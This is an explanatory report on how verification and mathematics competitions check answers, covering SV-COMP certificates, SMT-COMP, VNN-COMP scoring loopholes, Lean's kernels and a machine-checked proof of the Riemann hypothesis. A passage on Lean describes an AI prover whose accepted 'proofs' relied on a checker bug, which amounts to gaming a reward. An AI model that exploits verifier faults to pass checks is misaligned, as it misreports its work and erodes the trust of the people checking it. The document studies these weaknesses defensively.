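The finalists' main answer is that their systems are cheaper. Trail of Bits' Trent Brunson told Cybersecurity Dive that a company might spend $50,000 or $75,000 on a commercial model without realising it and get little of value. The finalists have an interest in saying so, but the OSS-CRS trial partly supports them. It spent at most $400 on language models for ten bugs, or at most $40 each, compared with OpenAI's $1,270. This comparison overstates OSS-CRS's advantage, however, because maintainers had confirmed only four of its ten bugs, and OpenAI was looking for a particularly dangerous kind of flaw in heavily studied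 code.

A better argument for AIxCC is that it gave the most points for repairing flaws, which is still harder than finding them. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested two leading models from the first half of 2026 on six complex flaws. The models seldom produced a patch that closed every known route of attack without otherwise changing the program's behaviour. Six flaws is a small sample, chosen for difficulty, and newer models may do better. But DARPA's Andrew Carney says that infrastructure companies are especially interested in the AIxCC systems' ability to check their own patches, which the teams had to develop for the contest.

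AIxCC may also have changed what people believed was possible. DARPA's Kathleen Fisher says in the podcast that specialists who entered had expected traditional program analysis to win and were surprised by how much the AI added. The AI companies saw the results up close because they had supplied the models. But they had strong commercial reasons to work on automated bug-finding even without the contest, and Zhang and colleagues date the jump in the models' security skills to early 2026, only about half a year after the final. AIxCC probably brought automated bug-finding forward by less than a year, though that estimate is too low if the contest caused part of the jump. The CGC's tools faced no such competition from AI companies' models, and their lead probably lasted longer.

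### Building the comparison in beforehand

Prizes often go to subjects that are already attracting inventors, which makes the prizes look more effective than they are. Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2012), in *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, found a good way around this problem. They studied the competitions that the Royal Agricultural Society of England held for new farm technology between 1839 and 1939. For part of that period, the society rotated its prize categories on a fixed schedule, so a category's turn did not depend on how fashionable it was. The prizes drew many more entries and improved the quality of patents at the time, and medals had a larger effect than money. Inventors switching from other work could not fully explain the gain.

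The size of the effect may not carry over from Victorian farm machinery to AI, but the method does. A sponsor of a contest in AI safety guarantees could list similar problems, such as keeping a drone at a distance from people and doing the same for a warehouse robot, and pick one at random for the prize. Progress on the others would show roughly what happens without a prize. With only a few problems the comparison would be crude, but DARPA had nothing like it for either contest.

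The sponsor should also run the best general-purpose model available, with no special tools, on the contest's tasks when the contest opens, at the final and a year later. If a general-purpose model catches up with the winners within that year, the entrants' software was a short-lived gain. The tasks may be more useful than the software, because a stronger model can still fail a good test, provided the organisers keep some tasks out of its training data.

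## How formal methods competitions check answers

Neither DARPA contest gave points for proving that a program has no flaw of a given kind, but researchers in formal methods have scored such claims in competitions for years. Running the program on an input can't confirm such a claim, so the organiser accepts it because they already know the answer, another program has checked a certificate, or no rival can refute it.

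### SV-COMP: known verdicts and certificates

The Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP) has tested verifiers since 2012. These are programs that try to prove or refute a property of another program, for example that it always finishes or that it never accesses memory it shouldn't. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) describes the 15th edition, which ran 74 verifiers on more than 38,000 C and Java tasks. Each task consists of a program, a property and the expected verdict. The verifier has 15 minutes of processor time to answer "true" or "false", and it may give no answer.

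Since the organisers know the verdicts, they can catch every wrong answer, but they can't tell a proof from a lucky guess. They therefore ask for a certificate, which SV-COMP calls a witness. For "false", it describes a route through the program to the violation. For "true", it usually contains *invariants*, statements that hold every time the program reaches a certain point. Suppose `a` holds `n` items and a program reads them all:

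```
i = 0
while i < n:
    read a[i]
    i = i + 1
```

The invariant at the top of the loop is 0 ≤ `i` ≤ `n`. To confirm that no read is out of bounds, a checker needs only three short arguments:

- The invariant holds at the start, because `i` is 0 and `n` can't be negative.
- If it holds before a pass, it holds after it, because the loop adds 1 only when `i` is below `n`.
- Whenever the program reads `a[i]`, the invariant and the loop condition together give 0 ≤ `i` < `n`.

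Finding a good invariant can be very hard, but a constraint solver can often check one quickly. *SV-LIB 1.0* (2025) defines a new format for verification tasks, in which a certificate can also contain a ranking function. This is a quantity that shrinks on every pass and so proves that the loop ends. Here `n − i` would work. For the drone that must stay two metres from people, the equivalent of an invariant would be a set of positions and speeds that no permitted wind could push the drone out of. The set would have to include the starting state and exclude every state within two metres of a person.

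In SV-COMP, separate programs called validators check the certificates. Where the rules require a certificate, a right answer earns points only if at least one validator confirms it. The verifier ESBMC-kind gave 9,729 right answers in the largest category, but validators failed to confirm a quarter of them, and it came second.

A validator has five minutes to check a certificate for a "true" verdict, down from 15 the year before. The organisers shortened the limit so that verifiers would have to supply certificates that make checking easier. By Beyer and Strejček's totals, the average verification run took about four and a half minutes of processor time and the average validation run about ten seconds, partly because validation had shorter limits. Validation still used almost as much computing overall, because the organisers ran every suitable validator on every certificate, 24 million runs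 in all.

SV-COMP has no supported certificate of correctness for memory safety, or for many programs that use arrays, floating-point numbers or dynamically allocated memory. In those categories, a "true" answer counts whenever it matches the expected verdict. *Circuit-Based Program Verification* (2026) describes creating and checking such certificates, and choosing their formats, as an active area of research. Progress is slow, but SV-COMP will make validation mandatory from 2027 for certificates of termination and for some properties of multi-threaded programs.

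Validators also make mistakes, and SV-COMP ranks them in a separate track. For most certificates, the validators' votes determine the right answer. At least two must reach a decision, and 75% of those that do must agree. By that measure, UAutomizer, the top validator for correctness certificates, wrongly confirmed 11 of the 74,061 certificates it decided. The organisers warn that these counts are not completely objective, since a majority can be wrong.

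### How sure a tool must be before it answers "safe"

SV-COMP gives 2 points for a correct "true" and takes away 32 for a wrong one. If a "true" answer is right with probability *p*, the expected score is 2*p* − 32(1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* is above 32/34, or 94.1%. In general, the break-even probability is the penalty divided by the sum of the penalty and the reward.

| Answer | If right | If wrong | Break-even confidence |
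|---|---|---|---|
| SV-COMP: "true" (the property holds) | +2 | −32 | 94.1% |
| SV-COMP: "false" (a violation exists) | +1 | −16 | 94.1% |
| VNN-COMP: either answer | +10 | −150 | 93.75% |

A proof scores twice as many points as a violation because it is usually harder to find, but both need the same chance of being right to be worth submitting. In AIxCC, by comparison, a single speculative patch was worth submitting if its chance of being right was above about one in 80.

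These penalties make blind guessing hopeless. A verifier that answered "true" for every C program in SV-COMP 2026 would have scored about −342,000 out of a maximum of 60,609, even if validators had accepted all its certificates. But a tool with a small error rate can still do well. The Java winner, JBMC, declared 13 faulty programs correct, and iekke took third place in the category for multi-threaded C programs with 22 wrong proofs and 44 false alarms.

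A 6% chance of error may be acceptable when the aim is to encourage research tools, but it is far too high for a safety guarantee. To demand 99.9% confidence, an organiser would have to set the penalty at 999 times the reward, and a single programming slip could then wipe out a team's score. Requiring a certificate is a better way to get that confidence, because the organiser no longer has to rely on entrants' judgement of their own reliability.

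### SMT-COMP: the answer that is hard to check

Many verifiers pass logical formulas to constraint solvers, so an error in a solver can lead to a false proof. SMT-COMP is the yearly contest for these solvers. SMT stands for satisfiability modulo theories, which deals with formulas that combine logic with arithmetic, arrays and the like. A solver answers "sat" if some values make the formula true and "unsat" if none do.

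The earlier puzzle was to find a number below 100 that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 15 and remainder 6 when divided by 11. A solver can answer "sat" and give 17, which anyone can check with two divisions. If the formula also requires the number to be above 32, the right answer is "unsat", and there is no value to check. When a verifier uses a solver to look for a bad input, "unsat" means that the program is safe.

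When a solver answers "sat", one SMT-COMP track requires it to give its values, called a model, and a separate program named Dolmen substitutes them into the formula (Winterer, Jonáš and Kolárik, *21st International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2026)*, 2026). This check works well. In the 2025 results for linear arithmetic on whole numbers, OpenSMT gave valid models for 3,975 of 4,158 formulas and made no errors (SMT-COMP, *Competition results for the QF_LIA logic in the Model Validation Track*, 2025).

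Even substitution depends on agreed conventions. The standard lets a solver choose the value of a division by zero, so a formula may be true only because of that choice. SMT-COMP has proposed a way for solvers to record that choice, because the checker needs it to repeat the calculation.

The organisers check "unsat" answers mostly by comparing them with other solvers' answers. If nobody knows the right answer to a formula, they count any answer as correct unless solvers disagree. They drop the formula if two solvers contradict each other and neither has made an error on formulas with known answers. A wrong answer therefore earns full credit if every solver gives it, or if only one solver reaches an answer.

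In another track, solvers must produce an *unsat core*, a part of the formula that is contradictory by itself. The organisers give the core to solvers with no recorded wrong answers and accept it if more of them answer "unsat" than "sat". Because different teams wrote these solvers, a majority is good evidence that the core is contradictory, but it isn't proof.

A formal proof would show that a solver's answer is correct. SMT-COMP (2023) introduced a Proof Exhibition Track, but none of the five tracks in the 2026 rules is for proofs, so a team gets no points for making its solver produce them.

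SMT-COMP punishes errors more severely than SV-COMP does. Within each division, the organisers rank solvers first by number of errors and then by formulas solved, so a solver with one error and 10,000 right answers finishes below one that answered nothing. The overall ranking is a little less severe. A solver gains 1 point for solving a division completely and loses 2 if it makes any errors there, with both scores multiplied by a factor for the division's size. Winterer and colleagues calculate that a solver able to solve everything should enter a division if the chance that a bug will show up there is below a third. In a division of 1,000 formulas, that means an error rate below about 1 in 2,500 if errors are independent.

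### VerifyThis: what a checker cannot judge

In the VerifyThis contest, small teams of people receive a description of an algorithm in ordinary language and typically have about 90 minutes to implement it, specify it and prove it correct with any tool they choose. A panel of judges then assesses how correct, complete and elegant each solution is, often with the team present.

The teams' tools already check the proofs, so the judges are mainly needed to check everything else, above all the specification. For example, if a team proves only that a sorting routine's output is in ascending order, a judge can see that the team still has to prove that the output contains exactly the same items as the input.

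Unfinished work is also hard to score automatically. One team may have a full specification with one step of the proof missing, while another has a complete proof of a weaker property. SV-COMP avoids this by fixing the program and the property in advance. An organiser who wants automatic scoring has to do the same, but then the contest no longer tests whether entrants can write a good specification.

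### VNN-COMP: proofs about neural networks

The Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) comes closest to a contest in AI safety guarantees. The property to be verified is typically *local robustness*. A network that labels an image *x*₀ "cat" is locally robust at *x*₀ if "cat" still gets the highest score for every image in which each pixel value differs from that of *x*₀ by at most ε, a small fixed distance.

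Testing can't establish this, because even tiny changes to one image produce too many versions to check. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection, has 3,072 pixel values. If each value can go up by one brightness step, go down by one or stay the same, a single image has 3^3,072 possible versions, a number with 1,466 digits.

The organisers publish each network in a common file format, ONNX, and each property in another, VNN-LIB. The property file describes a counterexample, in this case an input within ε of the original to which the network assigns a different label. A verifier either supplies such an input or reports that none exists.

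Most of the leading tools combine bounds with splitting. Consider a tiny network with one input *x* between −1 and 1:

```
h1 = max(0, x)
h2 = max(0, -x)
y  = h1 + h2
```

The claim is that `y` never exceeds 1.5. Both `h1` and `h2` lie between 0 and 1, so the simplest bound on `y` is 2, which is too loose to prove the claim. The tool then splits the problem into two cases. If `x` is at least 0, `h2` is 0, and if `x` is below 0, `h1` is 0. In both cases `y` is at most 1, so the claim holds. A real network has thousands of these `max` operations, and each split can double the number of cases. The best tools therefore compute much tighter bounds and examine many cases at once on a graphics processor.

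Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Its results depended more on the kind of problem than on size alone:

| Benchmark | Parameters | What the property covers | Solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU | 275 | Stability of a controller for a small drone | 80 of 80 |
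| safeNLP | About 4,000 | Rewordings of a sentence | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | About 13,000 | Turn advice to aircraft on collision courses | 186 of 186 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | Small changes to an image | 177 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Small changes to an image | 160 of 200 |

The largest network in the competition, an image classifier called VGG-16, has 138 million parameters, while large language models have hundreds of billions. Some of the properties to be checked on VGG-16 allow only a single pixel to change, which makes them much easier to verify than one would expect for a network this size.

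Vibecheck, a verifier that two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, took second place. It scored 2,279 points to the winner's 2,344 and had no penalties in the main track. AI can evidently now write competitive verifiers, and certificates become more useful as fewer people have read the code that produces the answers.

### When no rival can refute the claim

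VNN-COMP's organisers usually don't know the right answers. They check a counterexample by running the network on it, and if it is valid, every tool that declared the property proved loses 150 points. If no tool finds a valid counterexample, each tool that declared the property proved earns 10 points, even if it hasn't actually proved it.

A tool needs the 93.75% confidence shown in the table to break even only if someone exposes every false claim. If rivals find the counterexample half the time, the tool needs 87.5%, and if they find it one time in ten, 37.5%.

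This problem arises in practice with one entrant, SobolBox. It samples a network's inputs, searches around the most extreme outputs and reports "proved" if all the outputs it has checked stay within the limits. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound", yet the competition credited SobolBox with 204 of them. On LinearizeNN, a benchmark about steering an aircraft on a taxiway, it tied for first place with full marks, and 59 of its 60 answers were "proved". It received only two penalties in the whole track. A method that is right 99% of the time exceeds a 93.75% threshold, so a penalty of this size cannot separate very good testing from proof.

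The scoring also sets a minimum of 0 for each benchmark, so once a tool's total falls below zero, further mistakes don't lower its score. NeuralSAT solved 963 of the 1,080 safeNLP problems, but 86 penalties brought its total to −3,270 points, so it scored 0. A tool that could solve nothing on a benchmark could guess "proved" once without risk.

Ladner and colleagues' long-term aim is to require proofs for these answers, as researchers learn to generate them. That would deal with both problems.

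### Networks built to expose faulty verifiers

Two benchmarks were built so that the correct answers are known. For SAT ReLU, Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester generated 100 logical puzzles, half of them solvable, and turned each into a small network that has a counterexample exactly when the puzzle has a solution. SoundnessBench contains networks with hidden counterexamples that the usual search methods are unlikely to find. These counterexamples show that a "proved" answer is wrong even if no rival tool can refute it. The 2026 scoring did not use the known answers, so a tool that falsely claimed safety on either benchmark lost points only if another tool produced a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues say the organisers will explore judging entries by the known answers.

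The α,β-CROWN team proposed SoundnessBench, and its tool received one penalty on that benchmark. α,β-CROWN solved 59 of the 60 problems and Vibecheck solved 53, but the penalty dropped α,β-CROWN to second place. NeuralSAT received eight penalties.

The organisers penalised missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. Agate had 955 penalties, and its developer attributes its poor result partly to a late bug in the code that wrote counterexamples. SobolBox's two penalties were probably for false claims of safety, because they came on a benchmark where the leading tools found 12 violations and SobolBox found ten.

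Rounding makes even counterexamples hard to check. Mathematical descriptions of a network use exact numbers, while computers round after nearly every step. In earlier years the organisers accepted counterexamples that missed the limits by a tiny amount. This changed the problem slightly, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as right. In 2026 an input had to meet the limits exactly. If the network's output missed its limits by no more than 0.0001, the tool kept its points, but the organisers did not use that counterexample to penalise other tools.

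A guarantee for a deployed neural network would also need to cover the software that runs it. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) argues that existing neural network verifiers can't rule out faults in that software because they don't account for its rounding. The paper provides 912 verification problems in plain C, in SV-COMP's format, for networks of up to 170,000 parameters.

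### What a robustness proof says about safety

A proof of local robustness shows that a network gives the same label to every input in one small region. It doesn't show that the label is right, since a network that labels every image "cat" is perfectly robust. It also doesn't cover inputs outside the region, such as a different image or a road sign with a sticker on it. The region can be very small. In MetaRoom, a robot vision benchmark, the camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre.

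Robustness is also rare over larger input regions. Researchers trained one set of networks in VNN-COMP 2026 specifically to be easy to prove robust. A standard-sized network from this set labelled 57% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. When each pixel value could change by up to eight brightness steps, α,β-CROWN could prove that the label was right and would stay the same for only 35% of the test images.

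Other benchmarks are more directly linked to safety, but each is narrow. SafeNLP concerns a small network that recognises, for example, when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot. The proof covers a box drawn around the numerical codes of a sentence and its rewordings. It doesn't cover the separate language model that produces those codes, so the code for a new rewording might fall outside the box.

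LSNC-ReLU is closer to this reference's drone. The property to prove is that the controller keeps a simplified drone stable across a whole region of states, rather than only near one example. But the drone in the problem is itself a small neural network trained to approximate the equations of motion, so the guarantee applies to that approximation. Someone still has to show that a real drone behaves enough like the approximation.

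### Public tasks, small budgets and a new edition every year

These competitions cost very little compared with the $29.5 million in prizes DARPA offered for AIxCC. The only prize money that Beyer and Strejček mention for SV-COMP 2026 is €5,000 from Huawei for one demonstration category, and two companies paid for VNN-COMP's computing. Researchers who want to publish and compare their tools do most of the work. This arrangement probably wouldn't be enough for a task that needed a large engineering team from the start.

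Running a competition repeatedly has clear benefits. The first users of the ACAS Xu benchmark needed seconds to days to check each property, and some runs never finished. In 2026 three tools solved all 186 problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem, although better hardware accounts for part of the gain. Participation in VNN-COMP also grew, from eight teams in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025) to 11 teams with 13 tools in 2026.

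Old entries also stay usable, because SV-COMP requires every team to deposit its tool in a public archive under a licence that lets anyone rerun it. In 2026 the organisers ran 29 verifiers whose teams no longer actively supported them. By contrast, most of AIxCC's systems were hard for outsiders to run once the contest's cloud platform had gone.

When tasks are public, teams can tune their tools to them. SV-COMP's organisers ran 7.5 million verification runs during the 2026 training phase, seven times as many as in the final evaluation, and teams could study the results and resubmit. NNV's developers, whose tool came fifth in VNN-COMP, say they adapt their method to each benchmark. A high score therefore doesn't show how well a tool would do on a network or program its developers had never seen. DARPA avoided this by keeping its programs and planted flaws secret.

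VNN-COMP's participants also propose many of the benchmarks and vote on which ones count. The winning team proposed or helped propose seven of the 24 in the main track. One of these was LSNC-ReLU, on which α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 problems and no other tool solved more than nine. This needn't be unfair, since experts are best placed to write hard problems, but an outside organiser should write some of the tests.

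SMT-COMP has the most careful defences. Its organisers choose formulas at random and rewrite them slightly so a solver can't recognise them. The random seed combines numbers from all the entrants with the opening value of a New York Stock Exchange index, so nobody can arrange a favourable draw. The organisers also remove formulas that every solver has already solved in under a second. A team that builds on someone else's solver can win only if it beats the original's time-based score by at least 10%.

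VNN-COMP 2026 had a simpler way to spot problem sets that had become too easy. One of its organisers entered SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches briefly for a counterexample and then tries one round of bounds without splitting. It solved 1,551 of the 3,373 problems, including 149 of 150 on a malware benchmark. When a baseline solves nearly all of a problem set, the results no longer show which good tools are better, and the organisers can replace the set before the next edition.

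## Mathematics prizes and machine-checked answers

If entrants submit formal proofs, the organiser does not need to know the answer in advance or rely on rivals to refute false ones. Once the organiser has fixed the statement to be proved, a proof checker can judge entries of any length. The VNN-COMP entrant that sampled a network's inputs and answered "proved" would score nothing under this rule. Mathematicians now check some of their hardest results this way, and most of the problems they encounter are in the statements.

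### How Lean checks a proof

In the proof language Lean, a statement is a type, meaning a description of a kind of object, and a proof is an object of that type. Here is a proof that if A and B are both true, then so are B and A:

```
theorem swap (A B : Prop) (h : A ∧ B) : B ∧ A := ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The line takes `h`, a proof of "A and B", and swaps its two halves. Lean's *kernel*, its proof checker, works out the type of each part. `h.2` is a proof of B and `h.1` is a proof of A, so the pair is a proof of "B and A", which matches the statement. If the halves were in their original order, the types would not match and the kernel would reject the proof. The kernel checks a proof with a million steps in the same way.

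The proof may still rest on assumptions, called axioms. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* names three standard ones, and a Lean command lists every axiom a theorem depends on. The placeholder `sorry` appears in that list as an extra axiom. Rute (2025) roughly estimated on the Lean community's forum that each further axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

Lean's developers treat any AI-written proof that nobody has reviewed as possibly malicious, and they recommend comparator for prize competitions. The organiser writes the statement in a trusted file and lists the permitted axioms. Comparator builds the entrant's proof in a sandbox to contain its code, then exports the proof as plain data. Outside the sandbox, it runs that data through Lean's kernel and checks that the theorem matches the organiser's statement. The organiser must still trust Lean's logic, the kernel,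 comparator, the sandbox and the statement.

The kernel has turned out to need some of that trust. In August 2026 Lean's developers published two reports on bugs that threatened the kernel's soundness. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents have become very good at finding such bugs. Lean now comes with four more kernels, and one command runs a proof through all of them. One of the four, con-leche, has a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem, provided that set theory is consistent. A compiler bug could still undermine that guarantee, so the developers also translated con-leche into the programming language Rust and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. The two languages' compilers are unlikely to share the same bug.

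Joachim Breitner, who supervised Claude in writing con-leche, reports in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to, and he calls the worry theoretical. But AI provers have benefited from bugs. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes at least three "proofs" from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 that relied on a fault in older versions of Lean, which let a search command report success although the kernel had never checked the theorem. The two accounts are compatible, because a prover trained by trial and error can learn a trick that earns rewards without any plan to cheat. A competition organiser would receive an invalid proof either way.

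### Three prizes and their judges

In 2019, a group of researchers proposed the IMO Grand Challenge, which was to build an AI that could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the yearly contest for school students. The AI would receive each problem in Lean and have as much time as a human competitor. It would have to return a proof that Lean could check in ten minutes, with no partial credit, and its code would have to be public beforehand. Google DeepMind's system reached silver-medal standard on the 2024 problems with Lean proofs, but it took up to three days on some problems and its code was not public.

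The trading firm XTX Markets launched the $10 million AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) Prize in November 2023. In its progress rounds, entrants' models answer each problem with a whole number, which a computer compares with the known answer. Answers in the first round ran from 0 to 999, so a blind guess had about a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right. PR Newswire's *First AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize Won By Team Numina* (2024) reports that 1,161 teams took part and that the winner received $131,072. Entrants get their scores quickly. According to NVIDIA's *Math Test?*, the company's winning team in one round submitted a model every evening and had a score on 50 problems five hours later.

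A correct number can come from faulty reasoning, and many problems ask for a proof instead of a number. In June 2026 the AIMO Prize announced a contest in which experts grade written proofs of six olympiad-style problems. The organisers accepted human judging so that they could score the reasoning.

The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the solution to each of seven problems in 2000. Its rules require a published solution, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance among mathematicians. It has awarded one prize so far, to Grigori Perelman in 2010 for the Poincaré conjecture, and he declined it.

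| | IMO Grand Challenge | AIMO progress rounds | Millennium Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | A proof in Lean | A whole number | A published solution |
| Judge | Lean's kernel | Comparison with a known answer | Mathematicians |
| Time to judge | Up to ten minutes per problem | Hours | At least two years |
| Money | None | Part of a $10 million fund | $1 million per problem |
| Main weakness | Someone must translate each problem | Wrong reasoning can give a right answer | Slow, and open to dispute |

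### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

AI systems improved quickly at mathematics between 2024 and 2026. Google and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, solving five of the six problems, according to The Express Tribune's *Google, OpenAI earn gold at high school maths contest* (2025). A year later AI achieved a perfect score, as the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT reported in *Dirbtinis intelektas pasiekė 100 proc. rezultatą prestižinėje matematikos olimpiadoje* (2026). In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once, many with Lean code. Anthropic produced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

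On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which govern how the prime numbers are spread out. Alpöge's proof consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean and came without a paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages.

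The statement, by contrast, takes one line in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. If zeta is 0 at *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of the numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is ½. (Zeta has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so the statement excludes that point.) A contributor had added the first version years earlier, "just for fun", in the Mathlib update *feat (number_theory/zeta_function): relate to Dirichlet series*. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had then described the formal statement in a journal paper, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, so nobody could have shaped it to suit this proof.

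A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. They worked through four questions that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had posted eight days before in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

1. **Is the statement right?** It was Mathlib's own, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
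2. **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
3. **Does it prove that statement?** Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was identical.
4. **Is the proof valid?** Lean's kernel, con-leche, its Rust translation and several checkers by other programmers all accepted the exported data.

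Claude helped find the proof and also wrote con-leche, so relying on that checker alone would have been a concern. The checkers written by other programmers remove most of that concern.

The communities certified only the Riemann hypothesis, but Alpöge had also proved a generalised version for a wider family of functions. Rubinstein (2026) checked both in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. All 175,187 files compiled and passed Lean's kernel, and the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second kernel accepted all 1,484,729 declarations the theorems needed. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. It passed six kernels in five hours.

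Nobody has yet written out the whole argument in a form that people can follow. Rubinstein's draft guide runs to 265 pages, but it reduces the hypothesis to 13 further claims and proves none of them outright. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute called the announcement historic and said it would follow the struggle for a "rigorous human understanding" of the proof. The institute wrote its rules before formal verification was so effective, but it still wants acceptance to come from understanding. It has therefore not paid the million dollars, although the proof is correct.

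The length of a machine-checked proof also has a practical limit. When Buzzard tried to compile the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A contest needs a published limit on checking time and memory, or its organisers may receive an entry they are unable to check.

### Whether the prizes drove this

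The prize money probably contributed little to the largest results. Google and OpenAI won gold with general-purpose reasoning models, which they had strong commercial reasons to build anyway. The AIMO Prize limits which models entrants may use, so the companies' best systems could not have entered. The million dollars for the Riemann hypothesis had been on offer for 26 years, and Alpöge released the proof without the paper that Clay's rules require.

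The AIMO Prize may have done more for small, open models. The December 2025 Lean forum post *Kaggle, 38/50 already via open models, $2M prize fund*, by a since-deleted user, listed a first prize of $270,000 for the third round and $1,589,248 for solving 47 of the 50 problems. The leaders had already solved 38. But open models were also improving quickly outside the contest, and without a comparison group, it is unclear how much the prize money contributed.

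The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and the Mathlib library cost very little and probably mattered more than prize money. The IMO supplies six new problems every year that no model can have memorised, and AI companies wanted the prestige of a medal. Without Mathlib, which volunteers had spent years building, nobody could have stated the Riemann hypothesis in one line that everyone trusted.

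### When the statement is wrong

The kernel can't check whether a formal statement is the one people had in mind. Buzzard gives the example of a version of Fermat's Last Theorem for all natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* and every power from 3 upwards. This statement is false, though it looks right, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues looked for such errors in five standard collections of Lean problems. One problem, from a collection called ProverBench, is about finding all the whole-number solutions of *x*² + *y*² − 1 = 4*xy*. In ordinary notation, its Lean version is:

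```
for all integers x, y, u and every natural number n:
    if    x² + y² − 1 = 4xy
    then  x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ
```

The textbook had swapped two letters; the correct formula is *u* + *x*√3. The Lean translation also omits the original problem's definition of *u* as *y* − 2*x*, so *u* can be anything, and it requires the formula to hold for every *n* rather than for some *n*. When *x* = 0, *y* = 1, *u* = 0 and *n* = 0, the equation holds but the conclusion becomes 0 = 1, so no prover could solve the problem.

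The audit's programs raised 4,833 warnings across about 10,000 problems and produced a machine-checkable demonstration of the fault for 398 of them. The totals count some problems several times because the collections exist in several versions, and half of the 398 come from one collection that had declared its statements as axioms. Impossible problems lower every prover's score. When the researchers corrected 20 of them, one model went from solving none to three.

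Statements that are too weak do more harm in a contest, because someone can win by proving them. Harmonic's AI system Aristotle proved a Lean version of problem 124 from a well-known list by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but that version was easier than the problem Erdős had meant. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, nobody noticed until the AI found a trivial proof.

Lean's arithmetic causes similar trouble. Division by zero gives 0, and subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0. If an organiser measures the drone's distance from a person in whole metres and writes the safety rule as `distance - 2 ≥ 0`, the left side can never be negative, so the rule holds even when the drone hits the person.

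A statement can also have contradictory assumptions, from which anything can be proved. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a formal version of an entry in a standard handbook of mathematical functions. An AI judge compared the entry with an English translation of the Lean code and found the translation faithful to the entry, but the formal version's assumptions could not all be true. The project now tests for this by replacing the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless one. If the original proof still works, it doesn't depend on what the theorem concludes, and the assumptions are probably contradictory.

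A correct Lean theorem may differ from the theorem in the accompanying paper. Buzzard writes in his Xena post that, of about 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, around 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. He adds that OpenAI never claimed it did. Torres summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written proof.

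### What organisers can check

Comparator and several kernels catch most attempts to fool the checker. Making sure the problem statement is right takes separate work, some of it easy. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend announcing each problem with the Lean keyword `proof_wanted`, which doesn't add it to the list of known facts. The usual `sorry` does add it, so a prover can cite the theorem as its own proof. They also advise turning off a feature that gives a mistyped name a meaning instead of reporting an error. Before the contest opens, an organiser can also run the best available provers to look for a proof of each statement's negation or a contradiction in its assumptions.

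AI reviewers can help find the remaining errors. In the audit, GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the known faults in a set of 92 problems, but about three-quarters of its warnings were false alarms. Newer models are probably better.

Human reviewers also make mistakes. The audit lists as faulty a theorem about vector spaces because its Lean version omits the condition that one space has finite dimension. The audit calls this condition essential, but the theorem is true without it, given the axiom of choice, which is one of Lean's three standard axioms. The omission therefore changes the problem slightly without making it false. If experts at finding misstated theorems can misjudge a textbook exercise, a contest should have several people review each statement independently.

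### Long proofs and short statements

The Riemann hypothesis was an unusually good case because mathematicians had agreed on its meaning for over a century and could write it in one line using definitions they already trusted. Even in mathematics, this isn't always possible. A recent Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, but the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have checked those definitions carefully.

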